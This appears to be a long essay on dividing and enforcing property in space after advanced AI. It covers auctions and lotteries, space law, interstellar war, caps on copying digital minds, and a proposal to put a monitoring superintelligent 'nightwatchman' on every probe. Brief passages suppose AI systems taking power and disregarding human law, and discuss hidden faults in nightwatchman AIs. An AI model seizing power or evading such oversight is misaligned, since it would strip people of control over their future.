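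Managers can prevent this by basing quotas on catches from years that are already over. Alaska based its halibut quotas on landings from 1984 to 1990, and the fishery council did not vote on the scheme until 1991. But NOAA Fisheries' *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program for Sablefish and Halibut* (1997) notes that the council had discussed limiting entry for fourteen years before quotas took effect. Sablefish later came under the same scheme, and the number of larger boats catching it grew tenfold between 1982 and 1988. Some of their owners may have hoped to earn a future quota, though the departure of foreign fleets would also explain much of the growth.

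An auction avoids a race to build up a record, but interest groups can still lobby over its rules. Haddock adds that if claiming unowned resources makes a government richer, other governments will compete to claim them first. Even if a country's auction is orderly, countries may therefore waste resources racing for the right to hold it.

These fights matter because first allocations tend to last. Libecap concludes from the history of the American West that faulty ones are very hard to correct. Haddock thinks courts should generally enforce existing titles even if people acquired them wastefully, since the waste has already happened and secure owners invest more. That is probably right for any single title, but rivals who expect every title to be permanent have more reason to spend heavily on getting one, by arriving first or by influencing whoever writes the rules.

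## Assigning property rights in space before settlement

The farmer moved west ten years early because someone else would otherwise have taken the plot. If she had owned it from the start, she would have waited until farming it was profitable. The owner of a distant star system would also have reason to wait, mainly because getting there becomes cheaper over time.

Suppose the system is worth V to her at the moment of launch, and the launch costs K, which falls at a rate δ each year as technology improves. The interest rate is r. Another year's wait costs her rV, because every benefit arrives a year later, and saves her (r + δ)K. She does best to launch when the two are equal:

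K = V × r / (r + δ)

If r is 1 percent and δ is 4 percent, a title holder launches when the cost has fallen to a fifth of the system's value, V. Equal rivals without titles would launch about 40 years earlier, as soon as the cost fell to V, and the winner would gain nothing.

An owner with secure title can also send her probe more slowly. If a perfect launcher at home accelerates the probe and its own engine only has to brake, reaching a system 1,000 light years away takes a total of 100 tonnes of resources per tonne of payload at 99 percent of light speed, but only 2 tonnes at half light speed. The slower probe arrives 990 years later, and in that time a star like the Sun gives off only about a ten-millionth of its lifetime's light. An impatient owner might still choose the faster probe, since title removes only the need to outrun rivals. Owners of galaxies near the edge of the reachable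 universe also have to leave early, or they will never arrive.

The allocation has to cover everything within reach, or settlers will race for whatever is left over. They also have to believe the allocation will hold. If they see a 10 percent chance that first arrivals will keep what they take, arriving first at a system worth 100 units has an expected value of 10 units, and rivals may together spend that much trying to get there first. Each early departure then gives the others less reason to trust their titles, so a small doubt can grow.

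### Why agreement might be easier now

*Space governance*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests deciding how to allocate property in advance, partly because delaying expansion could require more international agreement than anyone can get. Rules for distant places may be easier to agree on than rules for nearby ones. Any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a given date, so it should care less about the distant future and be more willing to make concessions about other stars. 80,000 Hours admits that this may not hold in practice. Governments may also make promises that require no sacrifice now, which their successors then disregard once keeping them means giving something up.

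Uncertainty about who will be powerful later is probably a better reason to act early. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a future without early deals in which one power pulls ahead and the losers get nothing.

In an invented example, two powers each have an even chance of winning all of space, and each values a share of it by the share's square root. A guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each, and the gamble only 0.5. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it will insist on at least 81 percent of space, but the weaker side still gains by accepting the remainder. A bargain stays possible until the outcome is certain, although the terms get worse for the weaker side as its chances fall. But a power that values a share in exact proportion to its size, as a locust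 might, gains nothing by exchanging its chance of winning for an equal guaranteed share.

### What the law allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or by using or occupying it. The treaty sets no outer limit, so it appears to cover other galaxies too. A government that can't own a star presumably can't grant a citizen title to one, although some lawyers argue that the ban binds only states. Dividing up star systems would therefore probably require a new treaty or an amendment. It would also require a stronger commitment, because any member can leave the existing treaty with a year's notice.

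The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and forbidding anyone to own them in place. It also commits its members to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. The same rules apply to the rest of the solar system outside Earth, but not beyond the solar system. The biggest space powers never joined.

Under a 2015 US law, however, an American who recovers resources from an asteroid can own and sell them, though the United States expressly claims no sovereignty over the asteroid itself. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws on space resources. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, hold that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports fifty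 signatories and notes that Russia and China are not among them. The two have announced a lunar programme with its own rules.

A United Nations working group on space resources has a work plan that runs until 2027. It covers the exploration and extraction of resources but doesn't address who should get other star systems. 80,000 Hours describes it as slow moving.

The American approach resembles the rule of capture in oil fields. It may work well while there are few miners and many asteroids, but once several companies want the same asteroid, each has a reason to dig faster than the others.

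### Ways to divide the stars

The designs in the table differ in who has to be trustworthy. The last two are incomplete, since someone still has to choose the first owners.

| Design | Who decides | What owners pay | Remaining reason to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Whoever defines a person and sets the date of the count | Nothing | Extra claimants bring extra shares |
| Auction | The seller, who also decides where the money goes | The winning bid | Bidders can collude, and later governments can cancel a cheap sale |
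| Lottery | Whoever runs the draw | Nothing, or the price of a ticket | Organizers can rig the draw, and losers can ignore it |
| Shares by contribution | A judge of people's conduct | Effort, perhaps many years earlier | People can stage good deeds |
| Tradable claims | The owners, after a first allocation | The market price | Buyers can exploit sellers who know less |
| Reserves held back | A future institution | Nothing until the release | Settlers can leave early or try to control the institution |

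Sandberg's figure of 10 billion stars in the Milky Way is more than one for each person alive, so a lottery would only have to settle who gets which star. If the lottery were for whole galaxies, roughly half of humanity would get none, because only about 4 billion are within reach at 99 percent of light speed.

Equal shares work badly if people can copy themselves before the count. A lineage with *a* members gets a share of a/(a + b), where *b* is the number of people outside it. This is the formula from Dai's contest, with copies in place of burned galaxies. If copies are useful only for claiming shares, ten equal lineages would spend 90 percent of the value of space on making them. One remedy is to treat all descendants of the same original as one claimant, but copies may become very different people over time. Another is to count people as of a past date, as Alaska did with its halibut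 quotas. This stops the race to make copies, but anyone born later gets nothing.

Auctions do not require a census, but the most patient bidders would buy nearly all the distant systems. Income that begins in 1,000 years is worth about 22,000 times as much to a bidder with a discount rate of 1 percent as to one with a rate of 2 percent. The most patient bidders would only have to outbid the next most patient, so they might pay very little, and a government a thousand years later could easily decide that the sale had been unfair.

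Allocating shares by contribution raises a different problem, which is when the judges should announce their criteria. If they announce them early, people will do whatever scores well. Announcing them afterwards prevents gaming, but it also means the criteria can't have guided anyone's conduct. A vague promise to reward conduct that turns out to have been helpful might work a little better, but it would give the judges a great deal of discretion.

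### The plan in AI 2040

The most detailed recent proposal appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for AI development that forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. In the scenario, which they present as a recommendation, the United States and China delay creating superintelligence until 2040, and superintelligent AI systems then help human governments plan the settlement of space. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group moved the question of who gets how many galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

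A critical essay, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, describes the plan as giving many people claims to space and letting them sell, possibly after a waiting period. The supplement also discusses releasing a tenth of all resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. Another idea is to reserve a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. Since buyers can pay with assets on Earth, wealthy people would end up with much more of space than others, and the forecasters accept this as a drawback of an otherwise very good outcome.

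How concentrated ownership would become depends on how willing people are to sell. The world's wealth is roughly 60,000 dollars per person. Suppose each person gets one equal claim, and buyers spend a tenth of the world's wealth on them. If nearly everyone is willing to sell, a claim sells for about 6,000 dollars and the buyers get nearly all of space. If people hold out for 60,000 dollars, the same money buys only a tenth of the claims. Many people would probably accept 6,000 dollars for a place they never expect to see, and some might regret it if medicine later let them live for a million years.

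The essay compares the plan to the privatization of Russian industry in the 1990s, when ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. It favors making the claims inalienable, so that holders couldn't sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The ban on borrowing in Becker's model protects impatient households in the same way.

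An inalienable claim also blocks trades that would help both sides. A woman with a star 50,000 light years away might exchange it for a smaller one nearby. Allowing owners to swap stars but not sell them would preserve some of these gains, though people would look for ways to hide payments in swaps.

The same essay suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and each further shell of 1,000 light years later. If stars were evenly spaced, the first allocation would cover a thousandth of the stars within 10,000 light years, so early mistakes would affect very little. But the outer shells would remain unowned, and someone would have to stop probes from leaving for them. People could also use their first allocation to win the next one. The author expects later rounds to need some correction for this, but thinks the problem is solvable.

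### The earlier race for the solar system

An agreement about distant stars may have little effect if one country or company first gains control of the Sun. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages: control of Earth, of the solar system and of the galaxy. He thinks the first two matter most. Whoever dominates the solar system could send probes anywhere, and the other owners couldn't stop them.

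The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth. An industry that built solar collectors from asteroids, and used their power to build more, could grow exponentially until it ran out of material or sunlight. Suppose two builders grow at the same rate, without fighting, until everything is in use. If the first is k doublings ahead, its share is

leader's share = 2^k / (2^k + 1)

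A builder who is one doubling ahead has two thirds of the total, and one who is three doublings ahead has 89 percent. If the industry doubles every month, a head start of one year amounts to twelve doublings and leaves the second builder with about a fortieth of a percent. If doubling takes five years, the same head start gives the leader only 53 percent. *How to make the future better*, another Forethought essay, warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent superiority this way.

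A large lead may be hard to get, though. A rival with the same technology would have good reason to start at once, and the two would probably already be racing to expand their factories on Earth. The leader would need either much better technology or secrecy. Stone thinks a builder might disguise the early stages as asteroid mining, since thin collectors are hard to see from Earth, but he gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long. The contest could also end on Earth, before anyone builds much in space.

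The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight or asteroid material one operator can use. In AI Futures Project's partial solution for Earth, governments restrict the fastest growth to special economic zones that all sides can monitor. Astral Codex Ten gives an example of the imbalance this is meant to prevent. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the size of America's economy relative to China's would increase about ninefold within ten years. Similar limits would have to apply in space. So although countries may find it easier to agree about other galaxies, that agreement would mean little unless they first settled the harder question of the solar system.

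### Objections to dividing space early

*On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that people will one day trade shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. It attributes the idea to a failure to imagine how much superintelligence would change, including property rights. A human title would be worthless if AI systems took power and had no use for human law, but so would every other human institution. If several parties held power, they would still face the problem of the race and might want to divide space for the same reasons.

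Others question whether people alive today have the right to divide what trillions of later people will use. *Carving up the future* warns that, long before anyone launches a probe, powerful groups may quickly negotiate terms that are very hard to reverse. One reply is that refusing to decide would also bind future people, because it would leave everything to the descendants of whoever arrived first. Another is that owning a system need not mean ruling its inhabitants. The epilogue to *AI 2040* includes universal rights, which would limit what owners could do to them. Such rights matter even more if the shares go to governments, since a dictator could otherwise gain power over far more people than have ever lived.

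It is also unclear what would make a star system valuable, so equal numbers of stars could turn out to be very unequal shares if, for example, mass matters more than light. Giving everyone a fractional share in everything would avoid this, but billions of owners would then have to manage space together. Institute for Law & AI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that liberal institutions succeed by discovering better arrangements that nobody could have planned, and extends this view to large-scale space colonization. No one in the nineteenth century could have imagined that people would move from mining coal to operating ultrasound machines. This unpredictability is a good reason not to prescribe what owners do with their stars. It is a weaker objection to giving them titles, because an owner with a secure title can later change how she uses her stars.

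Forethought recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Intelsat, the international satellite organization, began this way in 1964, under interim agreements that were replaced by permanent ones in 1973. But a temporary agreement can renew the rush to settle if everyone expects unrestricted settlement once it expires, because settlers would build up their fleets in the meantime. It would be safer to agree that all probes stay at home if negotiations fail. Waiting a few centuries would sacrifice very little of the stars' resources, so the main drawback of this default is that it gives a veto to anyone who prefers that nobody leaves.

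Permanent inequality is a stronger objection to *AI 2040* than to allocation in general. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that extra galaxies differ from extra mansions because their energy can extend their owner's life. Someone with one galaxy might have to die a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. Her life would still be immensely long, and the essay would still count humanity lucky to get that future. One reader expects worse, since very rich owners could pay for laws that take even more from the poor. People who expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives also have reason now to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that delay their profits. Equal, inalienable shares would weaken that incentive considerably, though people could still compete to write the rules.

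Finally, some people think space should belong to everyone, as the Moon Agreement says of the Moon. If that means anyone can take whatever they reach, settlers would still race. But common owners can also limit use, as they did on the pastures of Törbel. A trustee could hold the stars for humanity, rent them out and divide the rent equally. Settlers would have no reason to hurry as long as nobody else could move into a system they had rented. The trustee would, however, have to collect rent from tenants thousands of light years away.

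## Enforcing property rights across interstellar distances

If a tenant a million light years away stopped paying rent, the landlord would hear of it a million years later, and a bailiff would need at least another million years to get there. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that no system of justice can work at such distances if it relies on observing and punishing wrongdoing. Forethought notes that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, the sailing time from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

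The delay helps an impatient thief more than a patient one. Suppose a thief seizes a system 1,000 light years from its owner, who can't respond in less than 2,000 years. If she has an annual discount rate of 1 percent, a penalty 2,000 years away counts for about two billionths as much as an immediate one. But if she doesn't discount at all, certain eviction after 2,000 years would leave her with almost nothing, because that is about a five-millionth of the life of a star like the Sun.

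Eviction is far from certain, however. It takes a lot of resources, and Forethought expects nearby owners to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences. The thief can also spend the 2,000 years fortifying the system, or use it up and move on. Hanson's frontier model assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that is still empty. There are two main ways around the delay. Owners might be able to defend what they hold without outside help, or an enforcer might travel with the settlers.

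### War between galaxies

In *War in space*, a 2026 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. In this scenario, two neighbouring galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, like the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each has a civilization that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can choose from three kinds of weapon.

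The first is a laser. If collectors around stars across the galaxy all fired at one planet, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about two milliseconds (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is too short). The victims get no warning, because the first light to reach them is the attack. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a habitat with an engine doesn't. The next table shows this for a habitat that changes its speed by 1 kilometre per second just after the attacker's last look at it.

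| Distance between attacker and target | Age of the information when the beam arrives | How far the habitat has strayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 4 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 420 times that distance |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 17 light years |

The second weapon is a projectile that can steer towards its target as it approaches. At 90 percent of light speed, it arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so an alert defender has plenty of time to respond. She only needs to push it off course with a laser, because space is so empty that the projectile will probably hit nothing else.

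The third option is an invasion fleet, which has to slow down before it arrives. If it brakes with rockets, their exhaust points straight at the enemy for thousands of years. When the fleet arrives, the enemy has all its industry at hand, while the fleet's own supplies are millions of light years away.

An unsigned physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several mistakes in this analysis but agrees that defenders probably have the advantage. Its main objection is that laser beams spread:

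radius of the spot = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the mirror

An infrared beam with a wavelength of one micron, sent from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, would have a radius of 29 million kilometres by the time it reached the next galaxy. According to the review, an attacker would therefore need a mirror far wider than the Earth's orbit. By the review's own formula, though, a mirror 4.5 million kilometres wide, about three times the width of the Sun, could focus the beam on a spot the size of the Earth. Even the 1,000-kilometre mirrors would deliver enough energy to destroy the Earth in about half a day, so the spread does little to protect planets.

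The review also objects that deflecting a projectile takes more than a small push. It estimates that moving a billion-kilogram slug 100 kilometres aside during its last light hour of travel would take about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating that slug to 90 percent of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender still needs only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker. Deflection works only if the defender sees the slug coming and it doesn't first split into more pieces than she can track.

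A better objection is that the analysis assumes two equally matched civilizations. Wiblin himself says that a young civilization, with its industry crowded around stars and planets, could suffer serious damage. To be safe, a defender also has to scatter its people and industry among billions of moving habitats, which use energy less efficiently than collectors around a star.

The defender's advantage is also smaller over shorter distances. An attacker 10 light years away has to search a region only a few times as wide as the Earth's orbit, and dividing the Milky Way would create billions of neighbours about that close. Wiblin's conclusion that conquest wouldn't be worthwhile is therefore more convincing for galaxies than for star systems. The philosopher Phil Torres is more worried about both cases. According to *Thomas Hobbes in space* (2018), he argues that the prospect of catastrophic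 war in space warrants extreme caution about expanding at all.

### Why strong defences don't protect empty systems

If defending a galaxy takes few resources, whoever settles it first will probably keep it. Wiblin expects a "cosmic land grab" lasting a few million years to decide ownership. He also expects little waste in the long run, because established civilizations are so hard to dislodge. That is a good reason to expect few wars, but settlers could still waste resources during the land grab, and secure possession makes them willing to burn more.

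Property titles don't help if nobody can enforce them. Suppose the owner of a system 1,000 light years away sends her probe at half the speed of light to save fuel. A trespasser who leaves at the same time but flies at 99 percent of light speed arrives 990 years earlier and can use that time to build defences. The fewer resources those defences take, the less chance she has of evicting him. If she expects this, she will send a fast probe too, and the titles will not have prevented a race.

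Easy defence also protects people who harm others without invading anyone. Besides the race itself, Forethought gives the example of a colony that creates suffering on an enormous scale while its neighbours can't stop it. A colony might also set off vacuum decay and destroy everything within reach. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that someone with the most advanced possible technology could do this deliberately.

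### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought proposes sending the enforcer along. The space supplement to *AI 2040* mentions this idea in passing, though Forethought notes that others had similar ideas before. The name "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman.
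2. In the colony that the probe founds, the nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone else. It monitors heavy industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
3. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman. The nightwatchman also stops probes that break whatever rules people have agreed on against wasteful racing.
4. It prevents the colony from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. To do this, it probably has to audit how the colony uses its computers.
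5. It may also enforce contracts between distant systems, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods such as research or defence against aliens.

The colonists decide everything else. The trespasser in the earlier example could no longer steal the system, because the nightwatchman at his point of departure would not let him launch. The owner could safely send her slow probe.

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all colonies and all time, is well below one. With 10 billion colonies in the Milky Way alone, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below 1 in 10 billion. That standard makes sense for vacuum decay, since a single failure could kill everyone, but it is stricter than necessary for theft. If one nightwatchman in a million failed, 10,000 colonies would go rogue, but their neighbours would still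 have their own defences. Early failures are the dangerous ones, because a rogue colony surrounded by unsettled space can send out probes that carry no nightwatchman, and the probes' descendants can do the same.

### Changing the rules and ending them

Nightwatchmen would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after everyone had voted for another prohibition or someone had discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Distance makes this slow. Collecting votes from across the Milky Way at its centre would take about 50,000 years. If a probe leaves at 99 percent of light speed and someone sends a new rule 1,000 years later, the message catches up with the probe 100,000 years after launch, provided it is still in flight. Eventually the expansion of the universe puts some settlements out of reach. Forethought doesn't expect many urgent updates, because people should learn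 which catastrophes are physically possible before they leave the solar system. It suggests delaying the first launches for this reason and to give people time to think about the rules.

The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available system, and ideally once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, so that a disaster in one could not spread to the rest. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But switching off would end the protection against extreme suffering. Star systems within a galaxy would also stay within reach of each other, because gravity holds them together, so their owners would have to rely on their own defences.

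### Drawbacks of the proposal

Forethought acknowledges drawbacks, the most serious of which may be that launching the nightwatchmen could fix their rules permanently. Rules that cover too much and are hard to change could end moral progress, but somebody will find a loophole in rules that are too narrow, or rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Some of the rules are also hard to state, much more so than a rule against landing on someone else's star. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum quotes the supplement's admission that working out the exact limits of a ban on torture and slavery might take a superintelligence considerable thought.

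Identical nightwatchmen would also share their flaws. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the nightwatchmen are faulty. If ten independent designs are spread evenly among the colonies, that chance practically disappears, but the chance that at least one design is faulty rises to nearly 10 percent. Using ten designs makes sense if a fault merely allows theft in a tenth of the colonies, but if a single fault could destroy the universe, it makes that outcome almost ten times as likely.

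Colonies might avoid this choice by using several designs at once. If each colony had three designs, and two had to agree before any of them acted or let a probe leave, the chance that at least two were faulty would be about 0.03 percent. But this assumes the designs fail independently, which is doubtful if the same people build all three.

Finally, the nightwatchmen would need to monitor a great deal, perhaps every large factory in every star system. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power. It thinks people will probably be able to build AI systems that provably enforce only the narrow code, but says it would probably oppose its own proposal if they can't.

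A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather experiment before anyone leaves. Humanity could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what goes wrong, and repeat this until people were using all the Sun's energy, instead of dividing the universe at once. This sensible plan would probably expose many bad rules. But signals cross the inner solar system in minutes, so it wouldn't test how a colony behaves after 1,000 years alone.

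### Whether this is still a market order

The nightwatchmen would let people trade more than they otherwise could. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in Andromeda. Earl wants more copies of himself to exist, and Andy wants hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. They agree that each will make what the other wants. But Earl can't tell from a distance what Andy's computers are running, and if Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for more than two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in each galaxy could check what the computers there are running.

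So owners would still trade freely and decide what to do with their stars. But the nightwatchmen seem to meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since they can defeat any threat to their supremacy within their domain and they control the allocation of territory and possibly taxation. They have no capital and can hardly talk to one another, but Bostrom requires neither. He counts even a shared moral code as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate a whole civilization. In his example, followers of the code give each other preferential treatment, so outsiders gain by joining. This works only if people can monitor one another, which they can't do across light years, so Forethought puts a monitor in every colony.

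The classification would become doubtful if the copies began to differ. Two nightwatchmen 1,000 light years apart might judge a borderline case differently, and one exchange of messages about it would take 2,000 years. If such differences grew, there would be many local authorities instead of one.

As long as the copies agree, the proposal is both a market order and a singleton, so someone who favours property rights in space doesn't have to reject Bostrom's conclusion. But the proposal prevents only some of the outcomes he feared. A colony that respects its neighbours' borders could still copy workers until wages fell to the cost of running them, or lose every value that didn't help it grow.

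### Rivals who never agreed

The nightwatchmen restrain only settlers who carry them. Suppose a defector secretly launches probes at 99 percent of light speed, and everyone else follows ten years later. If the others travel at the same speed, the defector reaches every system first. If they travel at 99.9 percent, they overtake her probes after about 1,100 light years, but she still gets everything closer than that. If dust and gas limit everyone to the same top speed, a ten-year lead might be enough to claim nearly all of space, provided she can fortify each system before the others arrive.

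Forethought therefore wants the nightwatchmen to be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win such a race. Slow probes, and probes that can't copy themselves, could leave earlier, but nobody knows exactly how capable a probe must be to win. Acting before launch makes enforcement look more feasible, because all the first launches take place in one solar system, where a signal takes hours at most to reach anyone likely to build a launcher. It also requires somebody to control every launch site there.

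An earlier proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would give this job to a single superintelligent AI on Earth, which the United States and China might agree to build together. It would prevent invasions and large-scale terrorism, and stop anyone from claiming space too early. The proposal compares such claims to an imaginary 1700 treaty in which England gives each of the other major powers a part of Canada in return for all of the Milky Way beyond Earth. People today would reject that treaty, because nobody who signed it could have known what they were giving up. The major powers could change the AI's duties or retire it, but only by consensus.

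One commenter pointed out that negotiations depend on what happens if they fail. On Earth, the fallback could be that everyone keeps what they own and nobody goes to war. Unclaimed space has no such obvious fallback, so the powers might have to settle some of the hardest questions before agreeing to build the AI. They could agree to keep all probes at home until there is a deal, but a power that expects to win the race may refuse.

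Alien civilizations can't sign a human agreement on property rights. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues proposed that advanced civilizations expand at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and permanently transform the regions they occupy. In their model, our seeing no such regions suggests that humans have appeared early in cosmic history. *Against grabby expansion* accepts the mathematics but denies that advanced intelligence tends to expand. However, a single expanding civilization is enough to create a rival. Seeing none is only partly reassuring, because fast settlers arrive not long after the light that reveals them. If they set out from a billion light years away at 90 percent of light speed, they are only about 110 million years behind that light.

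Such rivals greatly increase how much space settlers lose by flying slowly, but barely change how much they lose by waiting. Suppose aliens start now from a billion light years away and travel at 99 percent of light speed (ignoring the expansion of the universe). If human settlers start now at the same speed, the two meet halfway. If the humans first spend 1,000 years agreeing on rules, the border moves about 500 light years closer to Earth, a millionth of its original distance. But if the rules limit them to half the speed of light, they get only about a third of the way to the aliens' starting point and claim less than a third of the space they would otherwise have had in that direction. Rules against racing should therefore probably allow fast probes to distant galaxies, even if they require slow ones closer to home.

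## Population caps, reproduction treaties and cartels

The nightwatchmen would not keep wages above running costs. Doing so requires a limit on the number of copies, which several independent powers might set by agreement.

In the example of the digital lawyers, copying stops at 100 workers per original, when the wage has fallen to 2 dollars an hour. If all powers agree to stop at 16, the wage stays at 5 dollars and each worker has 3 dollars an hour to spare, a total of 48 dollars per original that workers would not have under free copying. But the owners of land and buildings earn 80 dollars an hour per original instead of 200, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against the cap. The cap also prevents 84 possible workers per original from ever existing, and on some views in population ethics this is a great loss.

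In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use a thought experiment to argue that limiting reproduction may be acceptable, even though it sounds like an attack on a basic liberty. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, a few would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and societies would probably restrict the practice before it bankrupted the welfare system. If such a rule would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce this fast.

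### Four ways to limit copies

The simplest instrument is a fixed cap on the number of copies each power may have. But a mind that runs ten times as fast does the work of ten, and Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be able to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. A cap would therefore have to cover computing time as well as the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom also warn of economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same machines. A cap would increase this pressure, and could shorten lives, because each living mind would take up one of a limited number of places.

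The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a more flexible system for human births in 1964. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (De la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his plan at length. Each girl would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, divided into units of a tenth of a child. A woman with ten units could have one legal child, and people could buy, sell, inherit or give away units. Later, the sociologist David Heer suggested that the government buy enough units to offset unlicensed births, and the economist Herman Daly wanted people to be able to bequeath theirs. No country has tried the system.

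Boulding expected his licences to reduce inequality, because the rich would have many children and become poorer. De la Croix and Gosseries find that this depends on the price of the licences. In their model, less skilled parents want more children, so they buy licences from the rich when the price is low, but sell them when it is high enough.

With digital workers, Boulding's argument fails for a simpler reason, which is that a copy earns money whereas children cost their parents money. At a cap of 16, the right to run one copy is worth 3 dollars an hour, the difference between the wage and the running cost. If licence owners can choose among many willing minds, they will pick one that works for 2 dollars and keep the other 3. The workers are then as poor as they would have been without the cap, even though the cap holds.

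A compulsory endowment gives the money to the copy. Suppose a maker may keep whatever a copy earns above her running cost but must first give the copy capital that yields 3 dollars an hour, which takes about 526,000 dollars at 5 percent interest. Copying is profitable only while the wage is above 5 dollars, so it stops at 16 workers per original, as under the cap. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule, that prospective parents post a bond to cover their offspring's needs. Unlike a cap, an endowment lets the population grow when running costs fall. If they drop to 1 dollar, copying continues until the wage is 4 dollars, at 25 workers per original.

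Governments could also limit hardware. Chip factories and power stations are much easier to count than minds, but a limit on hardware gets weaker as software improves. If the computing power a mind needs halves every year, the same machines can run about a thousand times as many minds after ten years.

| Instrument | Who gets the 3 dollars an hour | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The copies, unless whoever fills the places picks minds that will give it up | Run the same minds faster |
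| Tradable licences | The licence owners | Run unlicensed copies |
| Compulsory endowment | The copies | Create minds that hand the money back |
| Limit on hardware | The hardware owners | Write software that needs less computing per mind |

An endowment that the copy can't give away or borrow against seems the best of these instruments for the workers, but it also needs the most supervision. A limit on hardware to slow down cheats, combined with an endowment to protect the copies who do get made, would probably work better than any single instrument.

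If copies can vote, people have another incentive to make them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share her vote with her copies, so that making more of them would not increase her voting power. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later add, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that governments might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. This would remove a motive for the crime, but it would also disadvantage minds that had no say in how they were created.

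### When cheating pays

Suppose each power gets 10 units per period while everyone keeps the cap. A power that secretly makes extra copies gets 18 for one period. The others then discover it and abandon the cap too, and everyone gets 2 per period from then on. Cheating therefore gains 8 once and loses 8 in every later period. If δ is the weight a power gives to the next period relative to this one, it keeps the cap as long as

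8 ≤ 8 × δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ ½

The parties must value the next period at least half as much as this one. Impatience lowers this weight, δ, and so does doubt about whether the treaty will last, since nobody sacrifices much for an agreement that will probably collapse.

A period here is the time it takes to discover a cheat. For an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a payoff loses half its value in about 70 years. Patient owners could therefore sustain a cap even if inspectors took decades to find violations. The most patient savers also tend to end up with most of the wealth, which seems to make caps easier to sustain.

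The calculation assumes that a cheating power gains the same 8 units however long it goes undetected. If its copies double every month and detection takes a year, they multiply 2¹² = 4,096-fold before anyone reacts. A power that started with 1 percent of all copies then has 98 percent, and the others can hardly reduce its payoff to 2. If it expects to get more than 10 per period even after discovery, cheating leaves it better off in every period, and no value of δ makes it keep the cap. A more patient power then has more reason to cheat, because it gives more weight to the lasting gain.

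The next table shows how much the speed of copying matters. The first row is for a human population that grows by 1.5 percent a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time in which inspectors must act to keep growth below tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 47 years | 1.5 percent | 155 years |
| 10 months | 2.3-fold | 33 months |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 100 days |
| 1 day | As much as the hardware allows | 3 days |

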